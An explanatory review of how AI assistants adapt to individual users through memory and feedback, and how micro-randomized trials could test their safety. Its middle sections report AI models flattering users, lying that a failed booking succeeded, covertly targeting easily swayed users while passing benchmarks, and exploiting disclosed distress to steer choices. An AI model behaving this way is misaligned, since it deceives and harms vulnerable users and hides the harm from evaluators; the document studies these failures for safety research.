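# Testing the safety of AI assistants that keep adapting to individual users

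## What is an adapting assistant, and why is a test before release not enough?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built on a large language model, a neural network that writes text in reply to what a user types. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. Before release, the developer tests the assistant with fixed sets of questions and has people try to provoke harmful answers. When these products were new, they carried nothing over from one conversation to the next, so until the next model update, a user's hundredth conversation was with the same assistant the developer had tested.

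Many assistants now adapt to their users. *Adaptation* means any change in an assistant's behaviour towards one user that comes from that user's own past interactions. An *adapting assistant* is one that is built on a large language model and keeps adapting after release. It can answer the same question differently for two people, or for one person in January and in June. Passing a test before release therefore doesn't establish how the assistant will behave towards a given user months later. Health researchers face a similar problem with treatments that vary from day to day and person to person, and have developed two kinds of trial to address it. In a micro-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose what each participant receives, often hundreds of times. In an N-of-1 trial, a single person alternates between conditions in random order. Whether either design can measure the effects of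 an assistant's adaptation depends first on what changes inside the assistant and how quickly.

### Four forms of adaptation

The fastest form of adaptation is conversation history. With each new message, the application sends the model the conversation so far, so a remark in the second message can affect the reply to the fortieth. The effect is immediate and ends when the user opens a new chat. According to Google's help page for Gemini, switching off personalization for a chat stops Gemini from using past chats and connected apps, but Gemini can still use earlier parts of the same chat.

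A *memory profile* lasts longer. It is a stored summary of facts and inferences about a user, built up over days and months, which the system gives to the model in later conversations. The weights don't change, but the model now starts with a text that might mention a vegetarian diet, an exam in May and a fear of failing it. Some systems also search old chats when a question calls for it and give the model the passages they find, which has much the same effect.

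A *bandit algorithm* is a learning rule that chooses among a few options, observes a reward and shifts towards what has worked. Suppose an assistant can end its replies with a question, with a suggestion or with neither. The algorithm tries all three, records whether the user writes back, and then favours the ending with the best record while still trying the others now and then. It changes only a handful of numbers for each user, and a few dozen replies can be enough to move them. Because the changes are stored as numbers, the user has no sentence to read or correct. What the algorithm learns depends heavily on the reward. If it is rewarded for return messages, it will learn what keeps this person writing, whether or not the writing does the person any good.

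Updates to the model's weights are usually the slowest form. A developer collects conversations and ratings, trains the model further and releases the new version weeks or months later. Normally the developer pools data from many users and gives everybody the same new weights. A developer could also keep a small set of extra weights for each user and retrain them every night. Such a change would be the hardest of the four to inspect. A tester can copy a profile into a laboratory and read it, but examining a copy of the weights explains little, because neither the user nor the developer can simply read off what the numbers mean.

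### What consumer assistants use in 2026

All the large consumer assistants use conversation history, and the main development of the past two years has been memory. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, the April 2024 version wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 the company added a background process that goes through past chats and curates memories without being asked. A stronger version of that process has been the basis of ChatGPT's memory since June 2026. It also updates existing memories, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip once the date has gone by. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

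Claude's memory became available to free users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). It used to summarize conversations after they ended. Since August, it has added topics during the conversation, and the next conversation can already use them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that memory is on by default on personal plans but leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. It also describes a separate function for searching old chats. Gemini also personalizes its replies from past chats. That setting was on by default when Google extended it to all users in Canada, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.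 Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that it stays on even if the user declines the wider feature that connects Gmail, Photos and other Google apps.

Microsoft and Meta market their assistants in similar terms. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) quotes the head of Microsoft AI on a Copilot that "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". It also describes a tool Google launched in March 2026 to move memories from other companies' assistants into Gemini. With such a tool, an assistant can be adapted to a user before their first conversation.

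Public evidence supports adaptation through history and memory, but there is little evidence for the other two forms. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, but this changes a model that all users share and hardly counts as adapting to one of them. The companies' descriptions of their memory features mention neither weights for a single user nor a bandit algorithm that tunes replies to one person. The companies do not have to publish such details, so their absence proves little.

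### What a memory profile contains

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the one good outside study of what an assistant stores about its users. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat records through their right of access under European data protection law and donated them. The records held 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people. To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own.

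The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It labelled 52% as containing psychological information, such as emotions, desires, intentions or beliefs. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. But nearly three quarters of the psychological entries contained a "desire", which covers ordinary preferences as well as hopes for one's life, so the 52% includes entries that aren't intimate. GPT-4o rated 77% of all entries as stated in or paraphrased from the user's history, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. A request for bands like Nirvana, for instance, became an entry saying that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is harmless, but inferring a trait from a question could matter more in other subjects.

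A larger sample gave a figure close to the 96%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classed 95% as automatic. It too searched for trigger phrases, in several languages and with some allowance for misspelling, so both studies would miss requests in unusual words. Only a great many such requests would change the result much. The paper also found entries that recorded a passing symptom as a lasting condition.

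Both studies describe the older list of saved memories. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of individual entries, and as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data that users can export no longer included the entries. OpenAI notes that the summary may leave things out. Anyone checking the state of a particular user's assistant now has less information than the researchers had.

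### Testing an assistant with an empty memory

The trouble for a test before release can be put in two lines. Write *state* for everything the system has stored about a user at time *t*:

reply at *t* depends on (question, weights, state at *t*)

state at *t* + 1 depends on (state at *t*, question, reply at *t*)

A fixed benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, usually tests the first line only with an empty state. It doesn't test the second line at all, so it misses the loop in which a reply affects what the user says next, which affects the stored profile, which affects later replies.

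Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, set out to measure how much the first omission matters. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, in equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged into their own account, pasted in a prompt and copied the answer back into a survey. Nine of the thirteen prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. Two came from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and two from a benchmark of moral judgement. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface, where no user history exists.

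Answers varied more in real accounts than in models without history on all nine recommendation prompts. When asked for companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. On one medical question from MMLU, real accounts produced all four possible answers. The researchers then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, placing an invented profile or a borrowed chat history before each question. The change in scores was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. With GPT-4o mini and borrowed histories, 23% of the questions drew at least one response that had not appeared in ten runs without history.

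These results show that an empty-memory test samples too narrow a range of behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is and what causes it. Wang and colleagues picked benchmark questions on which the answers already varied, so the four questions cannot show how much accuracy falls in general. Part of the gap between the consumer app and the programming interface may also come from the company's own instructions, which the app adds to the model. The cleanest check would have been to ask the same people the same question with personalization on and off, in random order. Both models are now old. A different list of companies does not harm users, and the study observed each user only once and did not ask how the answers affected them.

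Developers test memory, but the published tests mostly measure whether it works. OpenAI reports how well ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences, and keeps up with the passage of time. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, preference-following from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. A system could score perfectly on all three and still be bad for its user. Anthropic's help page mentions safety evaluations of memory but gives no details.

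*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second line, the loop. It argues that some risks (dependence, loss of skills, slow shifts in belief) grow or appear only as use continues. In its example, a user mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Within one conversation, this may be curiosity about a topic, but spread over ten weekly sessions, it may point to a worsening condition. The amount of text is about the same, and each weekly session might look unremarkable on its own. A test that scores one conversation at a time therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

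This is a position paper, and the example is an illustration rather than a finding, but the reasoning seems sound. Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering the missing evidence. Records of ordinary use show natural behaviour over long periods but cannot separate the assistant's influence from other influences in a person's life. Simulated users expose nobody to harm, but their behaviour becomes unrealistic over long stretches. Randomized trials can establish causes, but participants may drop out or behave differently because they know they are being watched, and the trials rarely last more than a few weeks. Micro-randomized and N-of-1 trials are randomized trials that, unlike the usual kind, randomize the same person many times.

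### Support that adapts, and the vocabulary of trials

Both designs are used in mobile health, which delivers care and advice through phones and wearable sensors and aims to fit that support to a person's changing state. A prompt to take a short walk may help someone who has been at a desk for two hours, but it is useless to someone already out walking and dangerous to someone driving. An app can use the time, the location or a reported mood to decide whether to send anything. An assistant with a memory does something similar, but it can produce any text, whereas the designer of a health app writes the possible messages in advance.

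Suppose a woman who sleeps badly installs an app that can remind her at nine in the evening to put her phone away. Nine o'clock is a *decision point*, a moment when the system could act in one way or another. If she asked for the reminder only on stressful days, comparing nights with and without it would mix up the effect of the reminder with the effect of stress. So the app decides by a virtual coin toss each evening whether to send it. This is *randomization*, which means that chance alone determines which people, or in this case which evenings, get the reminder, so that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. The evenings without a reminder form the *comparison condition*.

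Her sleep that night is the *proximal outcome*, a short-term result measured soon after the decision point. Her real goal, feeling rested three months from now, is the *distal outcome*. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

Say that after 40 evenings, 20 of each kind, she has slept 15 minutes longer on average after a reminder. That difference estimates the *average effect*. It may hide evenings on which the reminder only annoyed her, and in a trial with many people it may hide whole persons. It is also uncertain, because sleep varies anyway. If her nights typically differ from their average by about 30 minutes (the standard deviation), the usual approximation for a 95% *confidence interval* is

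15 ± 2 × √(30²/20 + 30²/20) ≈ 15 ± 19 minutes,

or from −4 to 34. A method that yields such intervals will, over many repeated trials, capture the true effect about 95% of the time. Since this one includes zero, 40 evenings leave open whether the reminder does anything. With 160 evenings the margin would halve. The formula assumes that one night's reminder has no influence on the next night, which is doubtful for sleep and more doubtful for an assistant that remembers.

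For an assistant, the decision point could be the start of a new chat, when the system either gives the model the memory profile or withholds it. Some assistants already let users make this choice: Claude's users can turn memory off for a single chat, Gemini's can do the same with personalization, and ChatGPT offers an unpersonalized temporary chat. However, Google warns that a Gemini chat with personalization off can still go into the account's stored activity and shape replies in other chats, so a chat in the comparison condition one day can affect the assistant's replies the next.

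## What harm can adaptation do, and what has been observed?

For a system that learns from its users, the easiest rewards to collect are approval, such as a thumbs-up, and engagement, such as another message or a return the next day. Learning from them usually benefits the user, because people like correct answers and code that runs. But a reply can win approval without helping the user when the user can't check it, when the harm appears months later, or when it pleasantly supports a bad decision. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking asks whether one glass would matter. He may give a thumbs-up to a reply that tells him he can have it, while most people in his position would reward a franker one. If the system can distinguish him from the others by his memory profile or writing style, it gets the most approval by indulging him and being frank with them.

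Much of the research concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A model that doesn't adapt can still be sycophantic by flattering everyone in the same way, but adaptation lets it tailor the flattery to each user.

People tend to reward agreement, but not always. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In each, raters preferred the more validating of two replies more often than the less validating one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while raters in five countries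 who contributed to a dataset called Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given during a conversation are probably more like the Chatbot Arena votes than the judgements of recruited raters.

### Simulated users, a few of them easy to win over

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the whole argument. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, talk to users played by other language models. These users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then repeated the cycle. The settings were a therapy-like chat, a booking service whose tool returned errors, requests for advice about a risky act such as trying a first cigarette, and political questions.

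Within a few rounds the model behaved badly in all four. It encouraged users who wanted to steal or take drugs, and it told customers it had booked their flight when the booking had failed.

At this stage every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers made most of the therapy users reward good advice and left a minority who rewarded indulgence. Even when that minority was 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize its members from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The model used the same weights for all users, so it had learned to infer what a user was like from the text it was given, and a memory profile could provide the same kind of hints.

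The remedies gave mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. When GPT-4o mini was used to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, the harm often fell, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and began talking customers out of the trip, which is harder to catch. Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harm, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before the training.

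Because the users were simulated, these results are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what each user would reward, so they assumed that some people give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and tested how training on that feedback affects the model. The experiment cannot show how many such people there are, how reliably a model could identify them from their messages, or whether they would act on what they read. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Repeating the experiment on real people in distress would be hard to justify, and later work has instead tested parts of the argument separately.

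### Approval from real people

In the best-known case, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

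Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with those who keep the old one. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

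OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It therefore tested the update against much the same signals that the model had been trained to maximize. A trial of an adapting assistant would fail in the same way if its outcome measure were the assistant's own reward. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use evolves. In its longer account, the company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

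*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled example from Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts increased the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased it by 28%. The tone became bubblier. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". Automatic scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the heart predictor tended to mark down justified refusals. The researchers consider the smaller weight a healthy balance, but they did not study how users fared.

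Both companies changed weights that all their users share, so neither case shows a model targeting particular users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, although its assistants followed instructions and did not learn from ratings. The researchers told each assistant to steer a customer towards an option it would not otherwise have recommended. The customer's message either disclosed a difficulty, such as very tight money, or stated the opposite. Of 15 models, 14 pushed the option, and 12 used disclosed distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed in at most 2.1% of its replies. Across the nine open models, under a plain instruction, disclosing money trouble increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points and disclosing distress increased it by 6.7. Most of these models, then, can use a disclosure against the person who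 made it, and a memory profile keeps disclosures for months. It is still unknown whether an assistant would learn to do this from real users' ratings.

### What a memory profile does to the replies

Memory can also change replies without any training on approval. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 students at American colleges who used a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models answer ten personal dilemmas with no context, with a student's full history, or with a memory profile distilled from that history. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is in the wrong, and readers had blamed the person asking in all ten. A reply counted as *agreement sycophancy* if it did not suggest that the user had done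 anything wrong.

The profile raised the share of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a baseline of 30%. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history raised the share by 25 points, but the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect for GPT-5.1.

The 45 points may not all come from knowledge of the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the user's history. Even unrelated conversations containing nothing about the student raised the rate by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. An AI judge did the scoring and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

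To measure mirroring of political views, the students rated how closely the models' explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Here, adding a student's history made no significant difference by itself. The match improved only to the extent that the model could infer the student's politics from the history. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model understood the student's politics very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all. The ratings covered only two models.

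Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a broader test, with 14 models and 3,298 messages written to fit invented people. They counted only unwarranted agreement, not endorsement of correct claims. Giving a model a profile of the person asking raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else hardly changed it, which suggests that the profile's content does matter. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question.

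The way a system writes its memories also affects how often it adopts a user's mistakes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, a study from the software company Writer, generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They fed each conversation to one of three commercial memory products, then asked a question to which the belief suggests a wrong answer. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's error. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when given the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time when given memories from Mem0, one of the products. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the product.

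The researchers trace most of this to what the products leave out. Mem0 tends to store the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection, so the next conversation starts with the error and no record of the objection. When the simulated user retracted the claim, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A prose summary covering both sides of the conversation cut the usual rate from 41.0% to 12.8% without hurting recall. When the user had been right, memory also led many models that had been wrong to the correct answer.

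Zep, another of the three vendors, had already replied to an earlier workshop version of *Recalling Too Well*. Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice* argues that the test prompt told models to answer solely from the memories, so a large share of the apparent sycophancy was obedience. Zep has a product to defend, but the point is fair, and figures in the later version bear on it. On moral questions, these were the rates for each combination of material and prompt:

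| Material given to the model | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Part of the increase comes from the prompt, and more comes from the extraction. These results don't show how the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would perform, because outside researchers cannot reach it through the programming interface. A second Writer study, *The Price of Agreement* (2026), found that information about a user's preferences led most models towards wrong answers in financial tasks. Models that came across this information while working as agents were less likely to acknowledge its influence, which makes such effects harder to monitor.

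Personal information can also make an assistant more likely to disagree. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared replies from nine models with and without a sketch of an invented user. An AI judge decided which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality, so 50% means no difference. On requests for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but it more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%, so it usually challenged that framing more. In debates, however, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. Over ten rounds of argument, one model abandoned its position more often when the rebuttals drew on personal experience, but a sketch of the opponent alone had no such effect.

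Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. An adviser uses what it knows about a person to diagnose the problem, while a debating partner uses it to avoid disagreement. Their results also conflict with those of Jain and colleagues. Both teams used dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, but Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in how models assigned responsibility. They used different models and gave them randomly assembled personality sketches with no instruction to personalize. Either difference could explain the conflict. A trial that measured sycophancy with a single score would not show that an assistant had become both warmer and franker.

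### How a false belief can grow

These memory studies mostly score single replies, but harm could also build up in the user over many exchanges, even if the assistant stays the same. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with an ideally rational user. Say she wonders whether vaccines are safe, and at first thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion drawn at random according to her current belief. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

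Each piece of evidence points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. Because she takes the bot to be impartial, every reply multiplies her odds, in the direction it points, by

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5.

If a user receives twelve more replies for the false view than against it, the odds in its favour reach 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% certain of it. An impartial bot almost never makes her that certain of the false view. In each round, the sycophantic bot has probability π of picking whichever reply best supports what she has just said, true or not. If a few replies happen to favour the false view, she states it more often, the bot confirms it more often, and her belief grows stronger still. At π = 1, half of the 10,000 simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial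 bot.

Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A bot limited to true evidence still selected the items that supported the user's view. A user who knew the bot might be flattering her fared much better, but sycophancy still raised her risk when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the sycophancy was so blatant that she learned to discount it.

The simulation makes it hard to blame such spirals on foolish users. It provides little evidence of how common they are, because the simulated user gets evidence only from the bot and the researchers chose the simulation's numbers for plausibility. The simulated bot also has no memory. A bot that kept a profile of the user could know her opinion before she gave it, and might confirm it in conversations about other topics.

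### A changed reply and a harmed person

Nearly all of these studies measure what an assistant writes. *Individual-level harm* means that a particular user ends up worse off than they would have been without the adaptation. A reply causes such harm only if the user believes it, then acts on it or is changed by it, and no friend or second source corrects it. A student who is told she did nothing wrong may dismiss the reply, so studies of replies can overestimate harm. They can also underestimate it, because, as Kelley and Riedl point out, people may take a warm, hedged answer for agreement even where a careful reading finds none.

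Experiments on people show that manipulative replies can influence their choices, but the effect is hard to predict from the replies alone. In one of two 2026 experiments summarized by Jiang and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. In the other, with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's propensity to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects on people. Month-long trials have measured such effects, with null results so far for memory, although an average can hide harm to a few people.

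The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people convinced of outlandish beliefs. One was an accountant with no history of mental illness who had started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Nobody can tell from this case alone how he would have fared with an assistant that adapted to him less, or with no assistant at all.

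## How does a micro-randomized trial work, and how would one test an assistant?

A case like the accountant's has nothing to compare it with. An ordinary randomized trial provides a comparison by giving some people an app, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups at the end. This shows whether the app as a whole worked on average, but reveals little about which part of it worked, when and for how long. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed the micro-randomized trial to answer those questions. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 80 published studies that discussed or used the method.

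### The HeartSteps walking study

Klasnja and colleagues explained the design with HeartSteps, a phone app with a wristband step counter that encourages sedentary adults to walk. The app can suggest an activity that suits the hour, the weather and the place, such as a stroll to the office water cooler. Earlier data showed that working people's step counts varied most at five times of day: the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The team used these times as the decision points, so each participant had 210 over 42 days.

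A suggestion would be dangerous or pointless at some of these moments, so the app checked *availability*, or whether it is safe and possible to randomize a person at a given decision point. People were unavailable if they were driving, were already walking or had switched off suggestions for a few hours. The app then sent nothing and recorded them as unavailable.

For everyone else, it chose at random whether to send a suggestion. The team had planned a 40% chance of a suggestion, or about two a day. But *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) reports that pilot users missed roughly one suggestion a day because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket. The team therefore raised the *randomization probability* to 60%, with 30% for a suggestion to walk for a few minutes and 30% for one to stretch or move briefly.

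The proximal outcome also changed between the plan and the trial, from the steps taken in the next 60 minutes to those in the next 30. A window of 5 or 15 minutes would have left people too little time to act. A person's other walking over a full hour might have obscured the effect of a two-minute break.

In the 37 participants whom Qian and colleagues analysed, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −1% to 31%, so that result alone is inconclusive. The estimated effect fell from 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through, and this decline was statistically clear. People may have got used to the suggestions or tired of them. The analysis assumed a steady decline, which would bring the effect to zero after about four weeks and below zero after that, so the estimates for the last two weeks depend heavily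 on this assumption. In a second trial, the team used an algorithm that sent fewer suggestions to people whose response was fading. The effect of an assistant's memory might instead grow with time, because its profile of the user is nearly empty in the first week and fills up later.

### The causal excursion effect

At each decision point, a participant has two possible next half hours, one with a suggestion and one without, and only one of them happens. Nobody can observe the difference for one person at one moment. Because chance picks which of the two happens, however, researchers can estimate the average difference. They call it the *causal excursion effect*, and at decision point *t* it is

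β(t) = E[ Y(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1) − Y(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1 ].

E stands for the average over people. A₁ to Aₜ₋₁ are a person's earlier draws, with 1 for a suggestion and 0 for none. Y is the outcome that would follow those draws and a 1 or a 0 now. The condition Iₜ = 1 limits the average to people available at that moment. The effect, β(t), is the average difference between making a suggestion and not making one at this decision point, given that earlier suggestions followed the trial's own rule. To get a single figure for the trial, researchers average β(t) over all decision points, giving more weight to those at which more people were available.

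The effect depends on the trial's rule because the rule determines what people have already experienced. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends a suggestion every other day with one that sends four a day. On the second schedule, many people may have stopped looking at their phones, so the same message at the same hour would have a smaller effect. Each estimate would be correct for its own schedule. The effect helps a designer decide whether to act more or less often than the trial did. It does not compare always acting with never acting, as Lin and Qian (2026) point out in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*.

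### Estimation, sample size and missing data

Klasnja and colleagues expected to analyse such trials with the regression models that psychologists use for diary studies. Qian and colleagues warn that these models can give a wrong answer, however large the trial, if they include a variable that earlier treatment has influenced. The number of steps before a decision point is such a variable, and so is a user's mood before a chat. The recommended method, *weighted and centred least squares*, avoids this problem. In its simplest form it fits the equation

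outcome = prediction from the person's earlier data + β × (A − p) + error,

where *A* is 1 if the app acted and 0 if it didn't, and *p* is the probability that it would. Least squares means choosing the numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible. Centring means subtracting *p* from *A*, so that the result averages zero whatever happened earlier. A poor prediction of the outcome then makes the estimate of β less precise but doesn't bias it.

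The weights matter when the probability of a suggestion varies. Suppose an app sends suggestions with 70% probability on sunny days and 30% on rainy ones. Most suggestions then fall on sunny days, when people walk more anyway. To estimate the effect at an even 50%, the analyst counts a suggestion on a sunny day as 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 of an observation and one on a rainy day as 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, and weights the moments without a suggestion in the same way. In HeartSteps the probability was constant, so the weights had no effect. The standard error also has to allow for the similarity between one person's half hours. With fewer than about 50 participants, Qian and colleagues recommend a further correction.

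These trials need few people because each person serves in both conditions many times. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that HeartSteps would need 43 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation if people were available half the time, or 33 if they were available 70% of the time.

Missing data are a bigger worry. Zhang and colleagues say that most analysts drop the decision points that have no recorded outcome. They give the example of a person under stress who ignores both the app's advice and the survey that follows. The remaining data come mostly from moments when the advice was well received, so the estimate is too favourable. Researchers can check whether answers are missing more often in some circumstances than in others, but they cannot determine the size of the bias from the recorded data alone. Zhang and colleagues also caution that multiple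 imputation, the standard way of filling gaps with plausible values, doesn't always suit these trials. In a trial of an assistant, the server would record every reply, but the user's mood after an upsetting conversation would probably be missing.

### Two applications to conversational AI

In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) used the design with 25 graduate students of psychotherapy. For five weeks, the students practised by talking aloud to patients played by an OpenAI model. After each practice, the system picked one of four review exercises with equal probability. The exercises differed in whether they included feedback from another language model, and in whether they asked the student to reflect on the whole session or on particular things they had said. Students practised when they liked, so each was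 randomized between 1 and 14 times, with a median of 7.

Right after the review, students rated how much they had learned on a 7-point scale. These were the estimates for the four exercises:

| Exercise | Perceived learning | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no feedback (reference) | 4.61 | – |
| Whole session, with feedback | +0.05 | −0.91 to 1.02 |
| Particular remarks, no feedback | −0.55 | −2.18 to 1.08 |
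| Particular remarks, with feedback | +1.29 | 0.29 to 2.29 |

Only the combination of feedback and close reflection helped. But in students' next practice, software that scored the transcripts found fewer strong questions after this exercise than after the reference exercise, a drop of 0.129 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.25). Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out approaches that the software did not measure. The drop could also be due to chance, since the researchers estimated twelve effects on skills. The paper also prints identical figures for two of the four skills, apparently by mistake. Even so, a developer who collected only the ratings would have had no reason to investigate further.

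The ratings are weak evidence because students rated only 91 of the 171 practices and may have been less inclined to rate an exercise that bored them. They also completed the reflection in only 16 of the 88 sessions that called for close reflection and 1 of the 48 that called for general reflection. The 1.29 points therefore measure the effect of offering the exercise rather than completing it.

A software fault also sometimes kept the whole-session questions from appearing, affecting 48% of the decision points in the two conditions that used them. The researchers treated those decision points as unavailable. But availability should be determined before randomization, and here it depended on the assigned condition, because the fault could remove data from only two of the four conditions. This matters little if the fault occurred at random, but if it affected certain students or weeks more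 than others, the conditions are no longer comparable. When the researchers included every decision point in the analysis, the effect was 1.00 (0.32 to 1.67), so the main finding still holds.

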